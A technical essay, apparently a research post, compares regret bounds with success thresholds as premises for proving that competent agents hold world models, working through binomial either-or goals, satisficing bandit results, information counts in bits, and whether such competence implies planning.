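An agent that succeeds at least 90% of the time on every goal has a regret of at most 0.1, so whatever follows from that regret bound also follows from the success threshold. A threshold that applies only to attainable goals gives the same guarantee for those goals, but the agent's regret on all other goals can be as high as 1.

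A regret bound implies a weaker threshold. Wherever some policy could succeed with probability $\theta$,

$$V \ge (1-\delta)\,V^* \ge (1-\delta)\,\theta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the regret bound guarantees a success probability of only 0.81 on a goal with $V^* = 0.9$. It guarantees the threshold $\theta = 0.9$ only when $V^* \ge \theta/(1-\delta) = 1$, so it covers only goals that some policy achieves with certainty.

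An unconditional threshold is therefore the stronger premise and might reveal more about the environment, but often no possible agent can meet it.

### A threshold that no agent can meet

At $k = 15$, the more likely declaration is "at most 15", which succeeds with probability 0.57. No policy can exceed that probability on this goal, or 0.55 on the goal with $k = 14$. Therefore no agent, not even an optimal one, can meet an unconditional threshold of 0.6 or 0.9 on these goals.

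Other values of $p$ cause the same problem. As $k$ increases, the probability of "at most $k$" rises in steps from near 0 to 1. An agent can meet a threshold of 0.9 at every $k$ only if one of those steps goes from 0.1 or less to 0.9 or more, so one particular number of successes must have a probability of at least 0.8. In 50 attempts, only 0 or 50 successes can be that likely. Meeting the threshold then requires $p$ to be within about 0.002 of 0 or 1.

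An observer who is assured that an agent meets this threshold learns that the move almost always fails or almost always succeeds. A single declaration at $k = 25$ then shows which. The estimate is extremely accurate, but nearly all of it comes from the assurance, which describes the environment and not the agent. Where $p$ is 0.3, the assurance is false, so the observer can infer nothing from it.

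In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards, the required reward level may also be impossible to reach. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) calls a problem realizable if at least one option reaches the required level on average. In realizable problems, the agent's loss counts only shortfalls below that level, so a surplus at one step can't make up for a shortfall at another. If no option reaches the level, the paper uses ordinary regret. An attainable-goal threshold also separates realizable goals from unrealizable ones, but it drops the unrealizable goals without replacing them.

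### Which choices a threshold leaves open

With an attainable-goal threshold $\theta$ above one half, a goal counts if one of the two declarations succeeds with probability at least $\theta$. The other then succeeds with probability at most $1-\theta$, which is less than $\theta$, so an agent that does not randomise has to make the likelier declaration. As before, $F(k)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes. If $F(k)$ lies between $1-\theta$ and $\theta$, the goal doesn't count and the agent can make either declaration.

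Under a regret bound, the agent is free to choose when both declarations have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, as Richens and colleagues show in their proof. So the two criteria leave the same choices open, apart from exact ties, when

$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} = 1-\theta, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad \delta = 2 - \frac{1}{\theta}.$$

For a threshold below one half, every either-or goal counts, because one of the declarations always has a probability of at least one half. The agent can make either declaration when both have a probability of at least $\theta$, which happens when $F(k)$ lies between $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. The same formula therefore holds with $1-\theta$ in place of $\theta$, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves open the same choices as one of 0.9. Choices are open at 0.1 because the less likely declaration is often good enough, and at 0.9 because even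 the likelier one is often not good enough for the goal to count.

When the success threshold is exactly one half, every goal counts, and only the likelier declaration meets the threshold. The agent's choices then reveal as much about the environment as an optimal agent's would.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Equivalent $\delta$ | Values of $k$ at which the agent is free | Possible estimates of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
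| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.30 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.33 | 14 to 15 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.57 | 13 to 16 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.75 | 12 to 17 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.89 | 11 to 18 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.99 | 8 to 22 | 0.16 to 0.46 |

The estimate is wrong by at most 0.02 with $\theta = 0.6$ and by at most 0.08 with $\theta = 0.9$. An observer who doesn't know $p$ and sees the agent switch at $k = 15$ can place $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.33 if $\theta = 0.6$, but only between about 0.21 and 0.40 if $\theta = 0.9$.

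On these goals, a required success rate of 0.9 constrains a deterministic agent's choices no more than a regret bound of 0.89 does. The agent has to do well on the goals where one declaration is clearly better, and its choices on those goals reveal little about the exact value of $p$. Goals near $k = 15$, where the declarations are almost equally good, would be informative, but a threshold of 0.9 excludes them.

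Deeper goals make up for this. The argument from Chebyshev's inequality carries over, and for $\theta$ of at least one half it gives

$$\left|\frac{k^*}{n} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $k^*$ is again the point at which the agent switches. For any $\theta$ below 1, the error goes to zero as the number of attempts grows. A threshold of 0.9 triples the guaranteed error compared with an optimal agent, so the observer needs nine times as many attempts to get the same guarantee. A version of the theorem about world models therefore holds for attainable-goal thresholds too, at least for agents that do not randomise.

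### Why one half is special

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study bandit problems in which the agent wants an option whose average reward exceeds an aspiration level. If the level lies midway between the averages of the best and second-best options, only the best one is satisfactory, so looking for a satisfactory option is the same as looking for the best.

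Shinriki and colleagues' agent values each option by subtracting the success threshold from the option's average reward so far and multiplying the result by the share of past trials spent on that option. When every option falls short of the threshold, a rarely tried option has only a small negative value, so the agent tries it next. If the threshold is higher than any option can reach, the agent keeps exploring indefinitely. In their simulations, adjusting the threshold based on the evidence reduced the agent's regret.

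For most pairs of options, an observer has to know both averages to find the midpoint. The either-or goals are an exception. Their two success probabilities are $F(k)$ and $1-F(k)$, so the midpoint is one half for every $k$ and every $p$. An observer can therefore use one half as the threshold for the whole series of goals without knowing anything about the environment.

### Agents that toss a coin

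A success threshold of one half is uninformative if the agent may randomise. Without knowing $p$, the coin-tossing agent described earlier meets every threshold up to one half, including unconditional ones, and every regret bound of one half or more.

Thresholds above one half survive randomising rather well. Suppose the likelier declaration has probability $u$, and the agent makes the other one a fraction $w$ of the time. It then succeeds with probability at most $u - w(2u-1)$, so meeting the threshold on a goal that counts requires

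$$w \le \frac{u-\theta}{2u-1}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $1-\theta$, so the agent must make the likelier declaration more than half the time. An observer who sees which declaration the agent makes more often therefore learns as much as they would from a deterministic agent with the same threshold.

Regret bounds lose more. An agent that randomises can favour the wrong side as long as the likelier declaration has a probability below $1/(2(1-\delta))$. For $\delta = 1/3$ that is 0.75, compared with 0.6 for a deterministic agent. Setting this limit equal to $\theta$ gives a different equivalence for agents that randomise:

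$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}.$$

If the agent may randomise, a threshold of 0.6 is as informative as a regret bound of 0.17, and a threshold of 0.9 is as informative as a regret bound of 0.44. For deterministic agents, the corresponding regret bounds are 0.33 and 0.89. A threshold above one half therefore matches a tighter regret bound when the agent may randomise.

Thresholds just above one half are now the most informative, but they can be hard to use. With $\theta = 0.51$, the agent may make the right declaration as little as 51% of the time, even when one side is almost certain to succeed. An observer who can only watch its choices would need roughly 10,000 repetitions to distinguish this from a coin toss, compared with about 100 for $\theta = 0.6$.

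A success threshold also stops limiting $w$ abruptly. At $k = 10$, declaring "more than 10" succeeds with probability 0.92, and an agent with a threshold of 0.9 may make the wrong declaration at most 2.5% of the time. At $k = 11$, the better declaration succeeds with probability 0.86, so the threshold no longer applies to the goal and the agent may be wrong every time. Under a regret bound of 0.2, the permitted fraction of wrong declarations rises only from 22% to 24%.

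### Very hard and very easy choices

All these equivalences rely on the two probabilities adding up to 1. Suppose instead that a deterministic agent chooses between two courses of action with any success probabilities $u_1 > u_2$, and carries out its choice as well as possible. A threshold determines the choice only if it separates the two probabilities ($u_2 < \theta \le u_1$). A normalised regret bound determines it if $u_2 < (1-\delta)\,u_1$, wherever the two probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

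| Success probabilities | Threshold of 0.9 | Normalised regret of 0.05 | Additive regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.002 | either | only 0.04 | either |
| 0.99 and 0.92 | either | only 0.99 | only 0.99 |
| 0.92 and 0.88 | only 0.92 | either | either |

In the top row, one course of action is twenty times as likely to succeed as the other, but neither comes near the 0.9 threshold, so the goal doesn't count. In the second row, both meet the threshold. A threshold can determine a choice that the regret bounds leave open, as in the third row, but only when the two probabilities fall on either side of it.

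*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* goes back to regret when a goal is unattainable. Doing so would settle the choice between 0.04 and 0.002, but not between 0.99 and 0.92.

Some of the most precise ways of recovering $p$ depend on the agent's choices between unlikely outcomes. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask the agent to bet on exactly $r$ successes or exactly $r+1$. With 50 attempts and $p = 0.3$, no exact number of successes has a probability above about 0.12. A threshold of 0.9, or even 0.2, therefore does not constrain any of these bets.

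Under a regret bound, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters:

$$\frac{P(X = r+1)}{P(X = r)} = \frac{n-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the example, this ratio is above 1 up to $r = 14$ and below 1 from $r = 15$ on. An optimal agent therefore starts to prefer the smaller number at $r = 15$, from which an observer can conclude that $p$ lies between 15/51 and 16/51 (0.294 and 0.314). If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.05, the observer can conclude only that $p$ lies between 0.284 and 0.325.

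Lu and colleagues prove that, for $\delta$ below one half, the error of their estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ this is 0.023, about a third of the 0.067 that the general bound of Richens and colleagues gives for the same number of attempts. But the second term does not shrink as goals get deeper. With more attempts, neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely, so an agent with a small regret can choose wrongly between more of them. For $\delta = 0.2$, the guaranteed error never falls below 0.07, however many attempts there are, whereas the general bound goes to zero. Comparing neighbouring numbers therefore works well only for nearly optimal agents.

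A success threshold reveals just as little about the environment when applied to the simpler goals that Cifuentes uses, which offer $r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row. When $p = 0.3$, a single failure has probability 0.7 and two in a row have probability 0.49, so only goals that offer a single failure can meet a threshold of one half. From these the observer learns only that $p$ is at most one half.

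Depth causes difficulties for both criteria. Suppose the best policy completes a task 99% of the time and an agent completes it 94% of the time, so the agent's regret is about 0.05. If the goal is to complete the task 50 times in a row, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.61 and the agent with probability 0.05, which raises the agent's regret to 0.93. A success threshold of 0.9 stops applying beyond ten repetitions, because even the best policy falls below it.

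Lu and colleagues generalize this kind of deterioration to deterministic policies that consider only the goal and the present state. Any such policy that is suboptimal violates every regret bound below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Assuming a regret bound for goals of unlimited depth would therefore be almost as unrealistic as assuming the unconditional threshold, which is a good reason to set a maximum depth. An imperfect agent can still pass an attainable-goal threshold, because the goals on which it does worst mostly don't count.

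### Graded goals and several thresholds

A defender of thresholds can reply that the observer chose the wrong goals. The observer could instead ask the agent to commit to one course of action and succeed at least once in 57 tries. The probabilities of 0.04 and 0.002 then become 0.90 and 0.11, so the agent must choose the better action to meet a threshold of 0.9. For 0.99 and 0.92, the observer need only require two successes in a row, which have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.85.

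When the agent can repeat its attempts, a success threshold can distinguish almost any two success probabilities, because the observer can vary the number of tries until one option meets the threshold and the other doesn't. For example, if two options have success probabilities of 0.040 and 0.039 per try, the chance of at least one success in 57 tries is above 0.9 for the first and below 0.9 for the second. A regret bound of 0.05 on a single try would allow the agent to choose either option.

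Some events happen only once, like the placing of the charger in the earlier example. Under a regret bound, an observer can still recover their probabilities with Nayebi's lotteries, but under a single threshold the observer learns nothing from them. Suppose the threshold $\theta$ is 0.9, and an agent takes the lottery whenever the lottery's chance of winning, $\lambda$, is at least 0.9 and otherwise bets on the event. When it takes the lottery, it wins often enough. When it bets on the event, the goal counts only if the event's probability is at least 0.9, so the bet also wins often enough. The agent therefore always meets the threshold without knowing how likely the event is.

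Requiring the agent to meet several thresholds at once rules out this trick. Suppose it must meet all the attainable-goal thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Whenever one of these thresholds lies between $\lambda$ and the event's probability, the agent must choose the better option. An observer can then estimate the event's probability to within 0.1 by varying $\lambda$.

A set of thresholds like this is really a regret bound. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, $V^*$ is never more than one step above the highest threshold it reaches. The agent must reach that threshold too, so its additive regret is at most one step. To limit normalised regret instead, the thresholds should have a constant ratio: $1-\delta$, $(1-\delta)^2$, $(1-\delta)^3$ and so on. If $V^*$ lies between $(1-\delta)^j$ and $(1-\delta)^{j-1}$, then

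$$V \ge (1-\delta)^j \ge (1-\delta)\,V^*.$$

For a regret of 0.2, 15 thresholds are enough to cover every goal that some policy can achieve at least 4% of the time. A regret of 0.05 requires 63. A run of 50 failures has a probability of about two in a hundred million when $p = 0.3$, so covering it requires 80 thresholds even for a regret of 0.2.

The extra thresholds recover the lost comparisons, but they remove much of the appeal of a single threshold, which is that one only has to know whether $V^*$ is above or below $\theta$. With a series, one has to know which two neighbouring thresholds $V^*$ lies between, and the finer the series, the closer this comes to knowing $V^*$ itself.

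## How much an agent must know to meet each criterion

A complete model of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions contains 1,900 independent probabilities, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. An agent can do well knowing much less. For example, a driver who knows that the motorway is faster than the coast road can choose the right road without knowing how long either takes. We can measure such knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

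### One reward and n log m bits

Harwood and colleagues count the bits of information in an optimal policy for a single goal. Their agent gets a reward that depends on its current state, and tries to collect as much as possible over time. Its policy assigns one fixed action to each state, without using memory. If an environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, an observer who starts out knowing nothing about it gains $n \log m$ bits by learning which policy is optimal. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or roughly a fortieth of a bit for each of the environment's 1,900 transition probabilities.

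The number is the same for every reward function, as long as at least two states have different rewards. It also stays the same whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps, averages them over unlimited time, or discounts later ones.

The result is easy to check with two states and two actions. If the second state has the higher reward, the optimal policy always takes whichever action is more likely to lead there. The environment has four unknown probabilities, two for each state. From the policy, an observer learns which of each pair is larger, which is two bits of information, but not how large any of the four is.

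The general result depends on each of the $m^n$ policies being optimal in an equal share of all environments. The shares are equal because the environments where one policy is optimal can be paired with those where another is. Suppose two policies differ only in state 1, where the first goes left and the second goes right. If we swap the consequences of "left" and "right" in that state, the second policy has the same results the first had before. So if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it, and the swap pairs every environment in the first policy's share with one in the second's. Since the swap only exchanges numbers, it doesn't change volumes, so the two shares are the same size.

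Ties between policies could make this count wrong, but Harwood and colleagues show that they occur only on a set of environments with measure zero. The difference between two policies' total rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one environment in which the two policies earn different total rewards. The one exception is an agent that acts for a single step and can start in only some of the states, because its choices in the other states never affect its reward.

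Equal volumes mean equal probabilities only if the observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all environments as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that stays the same when the actions swap labels. For other priors, $n \log m$ is an upper limit on the average gain. If an observer is already 90% sure which of two actions is better in some state, learning the answer gives only 0.47 bits on average. Many real environments lack this symmetry between actions. For example, a driver already expects the brake to be more likely than the accelerator to stop the car.

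The proof also excludes goals that prescribe particular actions, such as the either-or goals.

### A single choice between two actions

Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a policy reveals if it is only within $\delta$ of optimal, but the smallest case is simple enough to work out. In a single state, an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, which succeed with probabilities $u_a$ and $u_b$. The observer initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each probability, independently of the other, so the possible environments form a unit square.

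When the agent chooses $a$, the observer can rule out the part of the square where that choice would violate the criterion. If a fraction $f$ of the square remains, the observer gains $\log_2(1/f)$ bits.

| What the observer knows about the choice of $a$ | Fraction remaining | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| It is optimal | 0.50 | 1 |
| Its normalised regret is at most 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| It meets an attainable-goal threshold of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
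| It meets an attainable-goal threshold of 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| It succeeds at least 90% of the time | 0.10 | 3.3 |

A regret bound rules out a fraction $(1-\delta)/2$ of the square. An attainable-goal threshold rules out only the environments in which $b$ reaches $\theta$ and $a$ does not, a fraction $\theta(1-\theta)$. This fraction is largest at $\theta = 1/2$, as with the either-or goals, but even there the threshold rules out no more than a regret bound of 0.5 does, because the two probabilities no longer add up to 1 and half the time they fall on the same side of the threshold.

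The table shows the least that an observer can learn from seeing $a$, because the agent might choose $a$ whenever both actions pass. If it instead tosses a coin in those cases, its choice carries one bit of information when only one action passes and none when both do. The average is 0.8 bits under the regret bound, 0.5 under the threshold of 0.5 and 0.18 under the threshold of 0.9. No agent that meets the criterion in every environment can have a lower average.

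A choice between two actions can carry at most one bit, so most of the 3.3 bits in the last row come from what the observer knows about the success rate, not from what the agent knows. The same is true of the unconditional threshold on the either-or goals. Anyone who tested action $a$ and found that it works at least 90% of the time would gain the same 3.3 bits with no agent involved. An agent that always takes $a$, whatever the environment, meets this standard in one environment out of ten, and its success there is no evidence that it knows anything.

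The same caution applies to the other rows, because the agent that always takes $a$ is also optimal in half of all environments. The bits count as knowledge only if the agent would have chosen differently in a different environment.

With more options, a high success rate can require knowledge of the environment. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and again every success probability is equally likely. About 100 of them will succeed at least 90% of the time. An agent that picks one of those 100 in almost any environment needs about 3.3 bits of information about the environment, and this time its choice of action must reflect that information, because an agent that always took the same action would usually miss the 90% threshold. Picking the best of the 1,000 would take about 10 bits.

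### Deciding how much is worth learning

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses this difference to help an agent learn faster when it has many actions. The agent looks for the first action on the list whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, rather than for the best action itself. The resulting bound on regret need not grow with the number of actions. If the average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, identifying this action takes about 4.7 bits, whether there are a thousand actions or a million. Identifying the best action takes about 10 bits for a thousand actions and about 20 for a million.

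The general theory comes from Claude Shannon's work on compression. His rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits needed to describe something if the description may contain a certain amount of error. For an agent, the thing to describe is the environment $\mathcal{E}$, the description is the action $\tilde A$ it aims for, and the error is the reward it gives up:

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{\tilde A} I(\tilde A; \mathcal{E}) \quad \text{with an average shortfall of at most } D.$$

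Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits the action carries about the environment. $D$ is the shortfall from the best action, averaged over environments, so it is a form of additive regret.

An agent choosing between $a$ and $b$ can remove nine tenths of its average shortfall with about half the information an optimal agent needs. An agent that knows nothing falls short of the better action by 0.167 on average, and an optimal agent needs one bit. If an agent chooses correctly when the two probabilities differ by more than 0.2 and tosses a coin otherwise, its average shortfall is 0.017 and its choice carries 0.64 bits. The policy that achieves the same shortfall with the least information errs less often as the difference grows, and needs about 0.54 bits.

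Usually a designer decides in advance what the agent should try to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work this out for itself as its beliefs change. At each step it looks for the target action that minimises

$$I(\tilde A; \mathcal{E}) + \beta\, E\big[(r(A^*) - r(\tilde A))^2\big],$$

where $r$ is the average reward of an action and $A^*$ is the best one. The designer sets only $\beta$, which says how many bits of learning it is worth to avoid a given squared shortfall. At $\beta = 0$ the agent has no reason to learn anything and acts at random. As $\beta$ increases, it approaches Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

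With a suitable $\beta$, the agent's expected regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$2\sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, I(\tilde A; \mathcal{E})} + 2T\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target's root-mean-square shortfall and $\Gamma$ limits the squared regret that the agent pays for each bit. This holds for every possible target at once, so the lowest of the limits applies. Suppose that $\Gamma = 1$, the best action takes 16 bits to identify, and an action with a shortfall of 0.01 takes 4. Over 10,000 steps, the limit is 800 for the best action and 600 for the easier target. The easier target gives the lower limit up to 40,000 steps, and after that its small loss at every step costs more than the extra learning.

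Arumugam and Van Roy tested the method on bandit problems with independent options, including one with 250 options. With intermediate values of $\beta$, the agent often settled on a good action sooner than it could have found the best one. With some values, it found the best action more efficiently than Thompson sampling. Their theory does not cover actions with delayed consequences, so it would not apply directly to goals that take several steps.

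All this assumes a fixed environment, in which the agent can stop learning once it has enough information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) studies changing environments, in which the agent must keep learning. To keep its regret per step below $D$, the agent must receive more bits of information about the environment per step than a minimum given by a similar rate-distortion function. For example, if the better of two actions changes with probability 0.1 at each step, always knowing the better one takes 0.47 bits per step.

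### The price of finding the best option

Counting bits does not show how long the agent needs to collect them. In a bandit problem, the agent learns only by trying options, and it loses reward whenever it tries a bad one. Lai and Robbins showed that if an agent does well in every such problem, its total regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials. The agent can never be sure that an option it has neglected isn't the best one, so it must keep checking, though less and less often.

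Suppose three options succeed 80%, 75% and 60% of the time. The first two are hard to tell apart, so by the Lai–Robbins formula, an agent seeking the best option must eventually try the 75% option about 310 more times for every tenfold increase in total trials.

An agent that accepts any option with a success rate of at least 70% doesn't need to know which of two such options is better. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, define a regret for such agents that counts only shortfalls below a chosen level. They distinguish two ways to relax the agent's goal. The agent can accept any option above the level, or it can accept being only reasonably confident that its option qualifies. In the second case, it can stop exploring altogether. To find an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best with an error probability of at most $\eta$, an agent needs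 a finite number of trials, which grows in proportion to $\log(1/\eta)/\varepsilon^2$.

Reverdy and colleagues also claimed that the new regret must grow logarithmically if the agent must be certain. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, showed that this is wrong. The claim relied on a theorem about agents that have to find every option above the level, but a satisficing agent needs to find only one.

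Their own method is very simple. The agent tries every option once. From then on, if any option's average so far is at or above the level $S$, it takes the option with the highest average, and otherwise it picks one at random. If the best option's true average $\mu^*$ is above $S$, the total shortfall below $S$ is never more than

$$\sum_i \left(\Delta_i + \frac{2}{\Delta_i} + \frac{2\Delta_i}{(\mu^*-S)^2}\right),$$

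where the sum runs over the unsatisfactory options and $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$ falls below $S$. The number of trials does not appear in this limit. In the example, only the 60% option is unsatisfactory, and the limit is about 40, even after a billion trials. Once an option keeps its average above the level, the agent has no reason to check the others.

If no option reaches $S$, the agent can never settle on a satisfactory one. Michel and colleagues therefore give a second method that keeps the shortfall bounded when $S$ is attainable and otherwise has the usual logarithmic regret against the best option.

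An agent judged by a success threshold is given a number that separates good options from bad ones, so this criterion does not necessarily require less knowledge than a regret bound. Michel and colleagues compare their result with a form of regret that Merlis and Mannor proposed, which ignores shortfalls of up to $\varepsilon$ from the best option. Under that criterion, the agent has the same tolerance but doesn't know what reward is good enough, because it doesn't know how good the best option is. Its regret generally grows logarithmically again, and stays bounded only when the best option is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward.

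An agent's ordinary regret can also stay bounded if the agent knows the average reward of the best option, even without knowing which option that is. Much of the advantage of a success threshold therefore comes from knowing the right level in advance, and whoever sets an attainable threshold must have that knowledge.

The limit above becomes useless if some options fall only just short of $S$, because $2/\Delta_i$ then grows without bound. This always happens when the options form a continuous range, like the settings of a dial. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* gives finite limits for such problems, which depend on how far the best option exceeds $S$. If that margin is $\Delta$, there are problems in which any method loses an amount of the order of $1/\Delta$, so the loss can still be large when $S$ is just below the best attainable level.

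Researchers have since begun to extend this work beyond simple bandits. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adds limited resources that the agent's choices use up. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner study environments where actions change the state in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*. They argue that many tasks we want agents to learn have plenty of good solutions, none of which stands out.

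### Knowing only the useful part

An agent may also know some parts of its environment in detail and others not at all. A block-stacking robot needs to predict what happens when its gripper closes on a block, but it may never need to predict what happens when the gripper closes on empty air. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) call a state-action pair an affordance if the action does roughly what the agent intends in that state. They prove that a competent agent's policy encodes a model of its affordances.

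The theorem assumes a bound on additive regret, although they summarise it as saying that agents that achieve their intents must have such a partial model, which sounds like a success threshold. For every task up to a given depth, the agent's probability of success may fall short of the best attainable one by at most $\zeta$. The agent may violate this bound on any given task with a probability of at most $\delta$ (which here is not normalised regret). As with any regret bound, an agent could meet this condition and still fail most of the time.

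An observer can recover the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, o)$ for the combinations of a state $s$ and an action $o$ that are affordances, where an action may be a routine such as picking up a block. The theorem guarantees nothing about the other combinations. If 30 of the 100 combinations in the environment with 20 states are affordances, the observer can recover 570 of the 1,900 probabilities.

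The proof uses the same either-or goals as before, but the occasional violations mean that the observer can't rely on the first switch. An agent might declare "at most $k$" once by mistake at a low $k$ and then return to "more than $k$". The observer therefore asks about every $k$ and chooses the switching point that disagrees with the fewest declarations. With $n$ attempts, the estimate is too high by more than

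$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}} + \epsilon$$

with a probability of at most $\rho^{n\epsilon}/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$, and the same holds for estimates that are too low. For 50 attempts, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is 0.08, and the estimate is more than 0.18 too high at most 3% of the time.

This allows for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, which is more realistic than a bound that holds on every task. But the theorem also assumes that violations on different tasks are independent, and mistakes that come from ignorance aren't, because the same false belief can cause errors on many tasks. The agent described earlier, which believes that a move succeeds half the time when it actually succeeds 30% of the time, makes the wrong declaration at every $k$ from 15 to 24, so asking about more values of $k$ would not correct the observer's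 estimate.

Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated robots, in which a large language model predicted the results of moving blocks. A search limited to affordances solved a three-block task in 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found no solution within its limit of four simulations. These results are averages over only four runs. They suggest that a model limited to affordances can be more helpful than a less selective one, but they don't test the theorem, because the researchers supplied the language model rather than recovering it from an agent's choices.

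## Whether either criterion implies a planner

An agent may know a lot about its environment without using that knowledge to plan. Neither a regret bound nor a success threshold can show whether it plans, because a table listing a planner's action for every sequence of observations would pass and fail the same tests as the planner.

The table would usually be enormous. If the agent receives one binary observation per step, a table with a row for every possible history of up to $t$ observations has

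$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^t = 2^{t+1} - 2$$

rows. That is 2,046 rows for ten observations and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for 50. For 300 observations, there are more rows than atoms in the observable universe, and an agent with many goals needs a table for each. But an agent can avoid planning without storing a table of histories, and on the either-or goals it needs very little memory.

### A world model without a planner

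An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ transitions. For each transition, an agent given either-or goals with 50 attempts each stores a switching point, the smallest $k$ at which "at most $k$" is the better declaration. The switching point for a transition with probability 0.3 is 15. When the agent receives a goal, it compares the goal's $k$ with the switching point for that transition and makes the corresponding declaration.

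The agent then has to keep returning to the state where the attempts take place. It does this using another list, which gives one action for each pair of current and target states, 380 in all. Richens and colleagues prove that there is always a fixed list of this kind that eventually gets the agent to its target.

This agent has zero regret on all 102,000 of these goals. Its two lists take up 13,140 bits, or about 1.6 kilobytes, at six bits for each switching point and three for each action. It also holds a world model, because dividing a switching point by 50 gives the transition's probability to within 0.02. But it doesn't generate courses of action or predict where they lead. It could even avoid comparing $k$ with a stored number, which might seem a little like planning, by storing the 102,000 correct declarations instead, in about 13 kilobytes.

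Someone presumably had to calculate the entries, and finding the routes involves a search outwards from each target state. That search took place before the agent received any goal, perhaps on another machine. The agent's success rate is the same whether it plans now or somebody else planned earlier.

A success threshold makes it even easier to do without a planner. With an attainable-goal threshold of 0.9, the agent needs only eight switching points: 0, 4, 11, 20, 30, 39, 46 and 50. For any transition probability, at least one of these gives the right declaration on every goal that counts, so three bits per transition are enough.

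### Every goal up to some depth

The agent with stored switching points can't handle any other kind of goal. Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes low regret on every composite goal up to some depth, a larger set that is much harder to cover with stored answers.

Suppose a goal specifies a set of allowed states for each of the next five steps. With 20 states, there are about a million possible sets for each step, and so about $10^{30}$ goals. Combining these goals with "or" gives vastly more. The agent's best first move depends on the later sets, because a state that satisfies the goal now may not lead to any state allowed at the next step. A planner with the transition probabilities can find the best move by working backwards from the fifth step, using about 10,000 multiplications, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each goal.

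The look-up-table objection still holds in principle. For any fixed depth there are only finitely many goals, so some finite table has zero regret on all of them. A finite table is enough even for goals with no deadline, where histories can be arbitrarily long, because the agent only needs to know its present state and how much of the goal it has achieved. But nobody could build such a table for goals of even moderate depth. An agent of realistic size that had low regret on all these goals would have to compute most of its answers. No theorem shows that the computation must consist of generating, predicting and selecting, although it is hard to think of a good alternative for the five-step goals.

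A regret bound is more demanding here than a success threshold that applies only to attainable goals. With a threshold of 0.9, a five-step goal counts only if some policy can succeed at an average of about 98% per step. In an environment where most actions have several possible outcomes, this excludes most goals that specify only a few states.

### Premises that might exclude tables

Altair's limit on program length rules out any table with $10^{30}$ entries, but it doesn't help with the either-or goals. A planner for those goals would need 1,900 transition probabilities at six bits each, or 11,400 bits, which is only 1,740 bits less than the two lists of the agent that doesn't plan. A planner also needs code to find routes and compare probabilities. If its code is more than about 220 bytes longer than the other agent's, the planner is the longer program.

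If the length limit is too tight, a fixed threshold may be out of reach for every permitted program. Altair therefore wants the limit to be at least the length of some ideal agent, but setting it that way requires knowing that length. Measuring regret against the best program within the limit avoids this problem, because at least one program always passes. But if only very simple programs fit, the one that passes will be very simple too. Either criterion still requires a proof that the short, competent programs are planners. Combining a world model with a planning procedure gives a fairly short competent program, but some other program might be just as short.

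Tables also fail when competence is required in a growing class of environments, because their stored switching points become wrong when the transition probabilities change. An agent can overcome this by learning, without planning. Before it receives any goals, it explores and counts how often each transition occurs. It then multiplies each observed frequency by 50 and rounds to get a switching point. If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent has made 10,000 attempts, it gets exactly 15 about 97% of the time. It doesn't need a list of routes, because it will eventually reach every state if it tries its actions in turn each time it revisits a state. This is enough for the either-or goals, which set no deadline. This agent has to learn because the environments vary, but it would have to plan only if the goals were richer or had deadlines.

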